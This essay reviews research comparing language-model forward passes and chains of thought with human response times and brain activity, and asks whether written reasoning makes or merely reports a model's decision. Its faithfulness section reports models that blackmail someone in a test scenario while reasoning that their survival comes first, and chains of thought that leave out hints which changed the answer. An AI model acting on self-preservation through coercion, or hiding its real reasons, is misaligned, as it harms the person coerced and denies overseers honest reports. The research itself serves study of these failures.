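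Goldstein's team tested whether the match in timing could arise just because early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and middle layers a blend of the two. They built 10,000 sets of fake middle layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better, so the processing in the middle layers contributes to the match.

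The temporal pole had the widest spread. Layer 1 predicted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. This gives

500 milliseconds ÷ 48 layers ≈ 10 milliseconds per layer

which is exactly what Newell allowed a neural circuit. A whole pass over one word would take half a second, or as long as five deliberate acts.

Dividing the half second by GPT-2 XL's 48 layers doesn't give a general duration for a layer, because the model's designers chose the number of layers. If Llama 2's 32 layers covered the same half second, each would correspond to 16 milliseconds, and with the example model's 80 layers, each would correspond to 6. The spread was also narrower in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, so a layer would have a shorter duration there than in the temporal pole. The temporal pole figure rests on only six electrodes, and the researchers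 averaged the signal over 200-millisecond windows, which blurs the timing of each peak. They also can't tell whether the activity before a word begins is a prediction of that word or a remnant of the earlier context.

Earlier studies found similar durations with sensors outside the skull. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), a language model's representation of a word predicted activity at the back of the brain 75 to 100 milliseconds after the word appeared, and in frontal regions after 250 to 375 milliseconds. *Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing with EEG and Language Models* (2024) compared a deep layer with the input layer, which encodes only the word itself. The deep layer had an additional effect after 600 milliseconds, so the brain's later stages may take longer than Goldstein's figures suggest. However, the deep layer's predictions had a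 correlation of only 0.03 with the recorded signal.

A layer's depth doesn't correspond to a fixed time, even within one kind of network. According to *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, the layer that best fits brain activity comes relatively earlier in larger models. Depth may also reflect how much context a layer has taken in. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), early layers best matched brain signals related to single words, while deeper layers best matched signals related to the whole passage.

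The brain also moves through the stages differently from a language model. The podcast had 5,000 words in 1,800 seconds, or one every 360 milliseconds. If the brain spends half a second on each word, it is still working on one when the next arrives. A language model's passes don't ordinarily overlap like this when it writes. Sejnowski (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, describes a transformer as converting a sequence in time into a sequence in space, giving the network access to all the words at once. He argues that brains maintain context dynamically, perhaps through waves of activity traveling across the cortex. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a brain region may work more like a recurrent network, which uses the same connections repeatedly over time, than like a stack of separate layers.

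### Changes of mind within a pass

Response times provide another way to compare people with layers. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before they get to Springfield, and the conflict slows them down. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same conflict inside language models. They applied the model's final scoring step to the output of each layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist, and calculated

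lead of the right answer = log probability of "Springfield" − log probability of "Chicago"

When a question about a capital had a tempting wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one at the end, which is the pattern that counts as a change of mind. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, the right one. When the wrong answer was less tempting, as with Marseille for France, all three favoured the right city at every layer.

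The researchers then tested whether such changes predict how much difficulty people have. They logged every keystroke, including backspaces, as 56 people typed the names of capitals, and timed another 41 people as they chose between two cities. They also used existing data on logic problems and on the mouse movements of 108 people who sorted animals into categories, such as deciding whether a whale is a mammal or a fish.

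This study is useful because it includes a comparison with the model's final output. A baseline formula predicted the human measures from the last layer alone, using the model's uncertainty and its confidence in the right answer. Adding a measure of change across layers improved many of the predictions. The study reports the improvement as a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one formula over another. It gives no single figure for the overall improvement, and many of the model measures were almost unrelated to the human measures they were paired with. Larger models predicted human responses better on logic problems but worse on animals.

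Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the whole forward pass and do not try to match particular layers with particular moments in a person's response. If a model's preference changes three quarters of the way through its layers, it doesn't follow that a person's preference changes three quarters of the way through their response time.

### Fast and slow measures of reading

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, do relate early and late layers to fast and slow human responses. They used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

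surprisal = −log (probability of the word, given the text before it)

People tend to spend longer on surprising words. The researchers calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 language models and measured how much it improved predictions of human reading data, beyond what factors such as word length and frequency already explained. The table shows the gain in fit, multiplied by 1,000, for four of their datasets. The last fifth of the layers includes the final output, which most earlier studies had used alone.

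| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the eyes first rest on a word | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Time before pressing a key for the next word | 23.6 | 7.1 |
| Time to choose which of two words continues the sentence | 1.6 | 31.8 |
| N400, a brain response about 400 ms after a word | 0.9 | 27.7 |

The two middle rows come from the same stories, so a difference between texts can't explain why early layers fit the eye-tracking measure and late layers fit the N400. Readers' eyes typically move on after about 200 milliseconds, half the time the N400 takes to peak, so in these data the later layers match the later response.

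The pattern has exceptions. In one N400 dataset, the first layers fitted best with one method of reading out probabilities and the last layers with another. The P600, a later brain response, didn't follow the pattern, and neither did the time people spend rereading a word. In tests across 13 languages, the best-fitting layers tended to be deeper than in the main results. But later work supports the general finding. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group in which shallow layers were a better fit for natural reading and deeper layers for difficult syntax.

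Kuribayashi and colleagues' explanation connects layer depth to time indirectly. Early layers make predictions like those of a simple model that sees only the previous word, while late layers use much more context. A reader's eyes may move on before the reader has used much context, whereas choosing between two continuations requires more context. Depth would then match the amount of context a person has used, and time would matter only because using more context takes longer.

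### Reasoning tokens and response times

For chains of thought, researchers compare response times with the number of tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem requires. de Varda (2025) reported these correlations for DeepSeek-R1:

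| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Problems within one task, averaged over tasks | 0.57 |
| All problems from all seven tasks | 0.92 |
| Average for each task | 0.97 |

The most striking correlation, 0.97, is the least informative because it rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and coloured-grid puzzles took the most, but almost any measure of difficulty would put these two at opposite ends. The 0.57 correlation comes from a harder test, which compares problems of the same kind. Its square is 0.32, so token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times within a task.

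Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison on six tasks with two open models from OpenAI. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation between task averages was about 0.89. Changing a setting meant to control how hard the models reason had little effect on the number of tokens or the correlations.

Their best evidence comes from arithmetic. Adding three numbers instead of two, or having to carry a digit, slows people down. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying had a clear effect on people when the sum appeared in digits but not when it was spelled out in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. This shared pattern is hard to explain if models simply produce long text by habit. But critics have evidence of such a habit, since Vankov and colleagues found lengthy reasoning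 even for 2 + 2. Hu and Wang reply that token counts can still rise with difficulty from a very low starting point.

The correlation seems to depend on how developers train a model. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on small models that learned by imitating the reasoning of larger ones. The small models still wrote long chains of reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models, which had learned from rewards for correct answers.

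Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the comparison to choosing the best explanation. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People had to choose between two explanations: Alec had jumped up in front of everyone, or Alec's phone had rung during a performance (the correct answer). Such problems have no formal structure that indicates their difficulty, so a model can't simply write more when it recognises a hard type of syllogism.

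Arthur tested 120 people on 160 of these problems and controlled for problem length, because longer problems take longer to read. With this control, the correlations with human times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step. R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude from this experiment that training for reasoning brings a model closer to human times. Averaging many attempts raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, which suggests that random variation in single chains lowers the correlation.

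### Where the match breaks down

The correlation doesn't hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on a task that Italian speakers had done in an earlier study. The task was to choose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning to a real word. People can do this by intuition, because parts of a word often hint at its meaning. Two of the models were reasoning models, and the number of tokens they used had no consistent relation to how hard people had found each item. This may be because models split words into tokens by frequency, which can break up the parts that people respond to. A written chain of reasoning may have no steps that match the effort people put into recognising letter patterns.

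People and models also differ in when they spend longer on the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from three of de Varda's tasks. On the coloured-grid puzzles, models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people took longer on those that succeeded, while models wrote more on those that failed.

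A likely reason is that people sometimes give up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others kept working without success. The models' failed attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful attempts, even at the same length. An extra minute of human work and an extra thousand tokens can reflect different behaviour, although both are more common on hard problems. The contrast varies by task. In a test of relational reasoning, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

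A person who solves two unrelated problems in a row should take about as long as the two would take separately, added together. Newell's scale relies on this addition, since a task lasts as long as the unit tasks it contains. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test of ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. No model's effort on the pairs matched what its effort on the separate problems would predict.

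### Matching order without a common clock

The evidence for a pass and the evidence for a chain look like this side by side:

| AI step | Human counterpart | Human duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last layer, for one word | Activity in the temporal pole | About 500 ms | Correlation of 0.93 between layer and lag |
| Early layers | First look at a word | About 200 ms | Better fit than late layers in most datasets |
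| Late layers | N400 | About 400 ms | Better fit than early layers in most datasets |
| Chain of thought | Solving a problem | Seconds or longer | Correlations of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 between them |

A model's pass over a word seems to correspond to a few hundred milliseconds of human language processing. That is longer than the 100 milliseconds Newell gives for a deliberate act, and most of it is spent understanding the word, not choosing what to do, so the match doesn't establish that a pass is one. The order of the layers resembles the order of stages in the brain. This gives some support to the mapping by composition, which places a layer near a neural circuit.

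The evidence on chains doesn't show how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. A correlation stays the same if every value of one variable is multiplied by a positive constant, so R1's token counts would predict human times equally well if it wrote 60 tokens per second or 2,000. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that each second corresponds to the same number of tokens. Suppose three problems take people 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and a model writes 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens to solve them. On the logarithmic scales that these studies use, the correlation is exactly 1, but a second of human thought corresponds to 20 tokens on the first problem and 500 on the third.

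Human participants in Arthur's experiment took 9.2 minutes on average for 40 problems, which works out to a mean of at most 14 seconds per problem. This is about the length of a unit task, so even a problem that requires weighing two explanations can fall within Newell's cognitive band.

Very few studies compare people and AI on the same time scale. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had people and AI agents play The Mind, a card game in which partners must lay down cards in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's hand is how long they wait. People and computer-using agents played in real time, while text-only models received written updates on how many seconds had passed. Both people and the best models played as if a partner's silence were evidence of high cards, but the models, unlike people, didn't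 adapt efficiently to their partner over the game. A text-only model can thus reason about a pause much as a person does without waiting through it.

Similar timing wouldn't prove that people and models think in the same way. Hu and Wang summarise an objection by the researcher Dujmović, who compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer on longer journeys, but a high correlation between their travel times wouldn't show that the car has wings. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish a shared algorithm. They defend it as a fact about how people and models distribute effort across problems. This pattern could arise because harder problems require more work from any system that solves them step by step.

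## Whether written reasoning makes the decision or reports it

A model could write longer chains on harder problems even if the text had no influence on its answers. It might settle on an answer while reading the prompt and then write a chain that only reports it, in which case the decision happened in a single forward pass. If the answer depends on what the model writes, the chain is part of the decision. Supporters of the forward pass and supporters of the chain disagree about which usually happens.

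### Four ways to test a written step

Suppose a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits adds four binary digits. Counting four for all five digits gives 20, which is an easy mistake. The model first suggests 20, then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and uses this to work out that the answer is 19. Researchers could test in four ways whether the conversion affected its final answer.

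| Test | What researchers do | Sign that the conversion mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Cut the chain off before the conversion and demand an answer | The model answers 20 |
| Alter | Double the 419,430 in the text | The answer changes to 20 |
| Resample | Have the model write something else at that point and continue, many times over | It gets 19 less often |
| Read early | Look for the answer in the model's internal activity before the conversion | The 19 isn't there yet |

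In the last test, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise a model's final answer in its internal numbers.

Early work used the first two tests. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, and replaced them with filler. The models' reliance on their text varied considerably between tasks and had little to do with how much the text improved their accuracy. They relied on it most in two sets of questions, one on logic and one on algebra, possibly because they couldn't answer these well without it.

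Those models are long out of date, and later experiments found problems with both tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave grade-school mathematics problems to two small models. When the researchers stopped a model after its first written step, it already had the right answer to fewer than 5 percent of the problems it would eventually solve. But when given a finished chain, the same models tended to copy the answer stated in it without retracing the steps. Corrupting a step while leaving the stated answer in place can therefore make the step look useless, even though the model needed it to find the answer.

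Another problem with handwritten changes is that text a model would never have written may have little effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning barely changed how often the models did so. The researchers then had the model generate many sentences at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

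### A few sentences that change the answer

Resampling avoids both problems, but it's expensive. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started from a new sentence in its place. They then discarded the cases where the new sentence meant much the same, and calculated

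importance of a sentence = distance between the answers with it and the answers with a different sentence

Sentences that set out a plan or questioned earlier work had larger effects than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When the researchers forced an immediate answer after every sentence, as older studies had done, calculations had the largest effects. A calculation produces the number, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. In Newell's terms, the planning sentence selects the operation that the calculation carries out.

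The question about binary digits comes from this study. The model's chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as it worked toward an answer of 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. If the model answers immediately after sentence 13, its answer doesn't reveal this improvement, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

From there to sentence 62, the chain fell into six blocks of 4 to 14 sentences, such as calculating the decimal value, noticing the conflict with 20, and checking the arithmetic. The blocks average about eight sentences, which is close to Newell's factor of ten. A unit of this size would help fill the large gap between a sentence and a chain, but the average comes from only one chain.

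The choice of problems favours the view that the chain of thought makes the decision, because a single sentence can most easily change the outcome when the model succeeds about half the time. If every line of reasoning leads to the right answer, no single sentence will seem important, even if the model needs to write something to get there. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary for reasons like this.

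A single chain of reasoning can contain both sentences that help make a decision and sentences that do little except justify it. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues resampled until this idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and the models' decisions hardly changed. Removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

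### Hints that models use but don't mention

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the real reasons for the answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by giving models questions with hints. A faithful chain should mention a hint that changed the model's answer, but the models sometimes left it out. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, at first made its chains more faithful but didn't solve the problem.

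In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. In 11.8 percent of these, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. The final answer alone left it out more than half the time, so the reasoning mentioned the hint considerably more often than the answer did. Such figures depend on how the cases are classified. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7 percent of cases as faithful and another rated 82.6 percent.

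A hint may change a model's answer through its chain of thought even when the chain doesn't mention the hint. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the chain's first few sentences into a prompt that had no hint, had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the chain.

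As Macar and colleagues copied more of the chain, the model chose the wrong answer more often, although it had never seen the hint. The effect usually built up gradually. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning". Across all the chains, models with a hint wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the model then no longer gives the hinted answer, the chain must have contributed to that answer.

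Researchers can also put the influence directly into the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with sentences such as one that advised against mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had used his name. As the title indicates, the inserted sentences affected the output, but the models didn't acknowledge the influence. The hint studies are therefore good evidence that chains of thought omit influences, but weak evidence that the decision is made outside the chain.

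### Answers that exist before the text gives them

Probes provide the best evidence that the forward pass makes the decision. Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in three ways at each stage of a chain of thought. A probe predicted the final answer from internal activity, the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, and another language model read the text so far and reported whether the text had reached an answer. They compared MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

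On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before a reader could tell which answer the model would give. When R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 percent from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate.

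| Model | MMLU (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

How easy a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, smaller versions of R1 needed more of the chain of thought to reach an answer than larger ones did, so probes found the answer later in the chain.

The text can also reflect a real change of mind. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe never fell below 90 percent confidence. These chains had fewer than half as many signs of reconsideration per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045). The researchers couldn't establish that such signs consistently came before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" may cause a change of mind or follow one.

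In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning chains of three open models after every sentence and measured the models' confidence in the answer they gave. They excluded questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Usually a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43 to 68 percent of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's chains, but 13 to 23 percent of the way through Gemma 4's.

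They then changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning chains on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the turning point and removed the text after it, and in 95 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. Many chains also passed through other confident guesses before the final answer. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, and different chains for the same problem tended to include the same wrong guesses. This comes close to Newell's idea of deliberation, because the model adopts a candidate answer and later drops it.

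Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the turning point has almost no influence, even when it rechecks the answer. This partly follows from how they define the turning point. If a late check had overturned the answer, the final answer would have appeared later, and the turning point would probably have been later too. A person's check also leaves the answer unchanged when it finds no mistake.

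Other experiments found no early decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain, and scored a probe's predictions of that choice on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored no higher than 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976.

A probe may also find information that the model isn't using. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used probes to read facts about a puzzle from a small network with about 90 percent accuracy, but removing the patterns that the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with the phrase "Decodability Is Not Commitment". In its arithmetic experiments,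 the model's own answer usually settled on the correct value only near the end of the chain. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is weaker evidence than it first seems for the same reason. Its probes could predict from the first few tokens whether a solution would be correct, but a model can be on course to succeed without having the answer yet.

The forced answers in Boppana's study avoid this difficulty because the model itself gives them. They show that the model often decides the answer to an easy question in one pass, and that the chain adds little. On hard questions, the answer mostly develops as the model writes.

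### Whether to call the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that readers shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as thought at all. They accept that writing it improves performance but deny that it leads to the solution in a way a reader can follow and rely on. Training usually rewards the final answer, so nothing requires the steps before it to be valid.

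Their most important evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes, each paired with its solution and the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find it. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every step the model writes. Valid steps and correct solutions were only loosely correlated. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze. These models solved new mazes as well as the first models or better, and accuracy fell only when the training data mixed matching and swapped steps.

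This is a serious problem for the chain view, because steps from the wrong maze can't contain the intermediate results needed to solve the right one. The text in these models may work more like filler tokens. But the models were specialised transformers, so the result may not carry over to general reasoning models. In the shell-game experiments, where each result depended on the last, small transformers succeeded only if they could read back what they had written.

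Kambhampati's group also found that models fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning with correct answers could outperform models fine-tuned on correct reasoning. They suggest thinking of the extra tokens as an addition to the prompt that makes a solution more likely:

chance of solving (problem + extra tokens) > chance of solving (problem alone)

The formula describes the effect accurately, but it doesn't rule out deliberation. It holds whether extra tokens help by providing a useful pattern or by recording a result that the model later tests and rejects.

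Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating "aha" as a sign of insight, because the next pass differs from the previous one only in having that token in its text. They are right about the mechanism, but one token can redirect everything that follows. Resampling can measure whether it does, and they explicitly exclude from their criticism research into how the tokens help the model. Their warning is well founded for people who read the reasoning. In one of their experiments, seeing it made people trust an answer more, whether or not the answer was correct.

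Whether a chain explains the answer truthfully is a separate question from whether the model needed the chain to reach the answer. The chains that didn't mention the hint failed as explanations but still led the model to its answer. Only the maze experiment counts against the view that deliberation happens in the chain, because the models there benefited from producing text whose content was wrong for the problem.

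### Reasoning without writing

Some models repeat their internal computation without writing anything between rounds. If they reason as well as models that write out a chain of thought, the chain may matter only because it lets the model repeat its computation, and the words may be unnecessary.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", makes the smallest change to the token loop. As Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, it doesn't turn the network's final list of numbers into a token. It returns the list itself to the first layer:

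ordinary chain: final list → token → next input

Coconut: final list → next input

The next step can then use all the layers, as in a written chain, but the model no longer has to reduce its result to 17 bits. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with these "continuous thoughts" stage by stage. Hao's team tested the model on finding a path through a network of logical statements. They concluded that the model can hold several possible next steps in one continuous thought and gradually eliminate the wrong ones, much like a search that explores all branches in parallel.

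*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut with a control that had fixed placeholders instead of continuous thoughts, so the control fed nothing back to the first layer. All the models used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Path task | Path task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
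|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the path task, the control did nearly as well as Coconut and showed the same apparent search pattern. Removing the continuous thoughts after training made almost no difference, so most of the benefit must have come from the training. In arithmetic, accuracy collapsed without the continuous thoughts, but a written chain of thought still did better than they did.

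Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the loop inside the production of a single token. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers read the text, four run repeatedly, and two produce the output:

state after round k = middle layers(text, state after round k − 1)

With 32 rounds, the network is effectively 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The repeated rounds resemble Soar's elaboration phase. More rounds improved the model's performance, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each round is another full pass through the shared layers, so each one takes time.

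*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of ordered intermediate steps inside this model's loop when it did arithmetic. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored only 24.87 or 38.13 percent, depending on the scoring, when it wrote out its reasoning, and it scored lower when it relied on the loop instead, regardless of the number of rounds.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two parts that run at different speeds, a little like Newell's levels. A fast part updates its state several times for each update of a slow part:

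fast state ← fast part(fast state, slow state + puzzle)

slow state ← slow part(slow state, fast state)

The model repeats this whole process up to 16 times, refining its solution, and learns when to stop. It has only 27 million parameters. Its developers reported 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32 percent on hidden puzzles and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

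ARC Prize then tested what produced the score. When it replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about 5 percentage points. The outer loop mattered more, since a single round of refinement added 13 points, but much of its benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one did better than a model trained with one, by more than 15 points. HRM also depends on a label identifying each puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it didn't see in training.

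The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor with about 7 million parameters, scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes 10.75 points of the model's performance to voting over 1,000 attempts, and reports that the model solved no puzzles without the right puzzle label.

Sudoku gives the clearest evidence that the loop itself helps. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with four other networks. The three networks that kept refining their solution made fewer errors with each of 16 rounds, while the other two stayed at more than 30 wrong cells out of 81. A looping network with one speed slightly outperformed HRM, so the hierarchy of speeds again showed no clear benefit.

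It is doubtful whether HRM deliberates when it does this. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can fail a puzzle with a single empty cell. On other puzzles, its answer suddenly became correct at one critical step. They describe this as guessing. HRM revises its solution, but there is little evidence that it compares alternatives and rejects one for a reason.

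These models show that a repeated cycle can help without text. But in both arithmetic comparisons, the same kind of network did better when it wrote out its reasoning, so the results don't show that large language models can do without text. Words may have an advantage because models learn from so much human text, or because developers have had more practice training models to write their reasoning.

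### Results that would move each side

If a model itself gives an early answer to a hard question and keeps it when researchers resample the reasoning, that would suggest that the forward pass makes the decision. GPQA-Diamond questions are the best evidence that the written reasoning makes it, but they would no longer support that view if new models answered them this way. Such a result would show where the decision happens, but describing the forward pass as deliberation would also require evidence that one layer proposes an answer and a later layer rejects it.

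Repeating the swapped-maze experiment with a large, general reasoning model could do the most to support the chain view. If training the model on reasoning from other problems removed the benefit of writing, the maze result would probably be peculiar to small, specialised networks. If the benefit remained on hard problems, it would be difficult to argue that the model deliberates in what it writes.

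A large looping model could show that deliberation needs a cycle but not words, and that it can happen before the first token of the answer. It would do so if it matched written reasoning on difficult mathematics, got worse when researchers removed rounds, and visibly dropped one candidate for another between rounds. For now, the leading companies don't show their models' raw reasoning, so outside researchers have to run most of these tests on open models.
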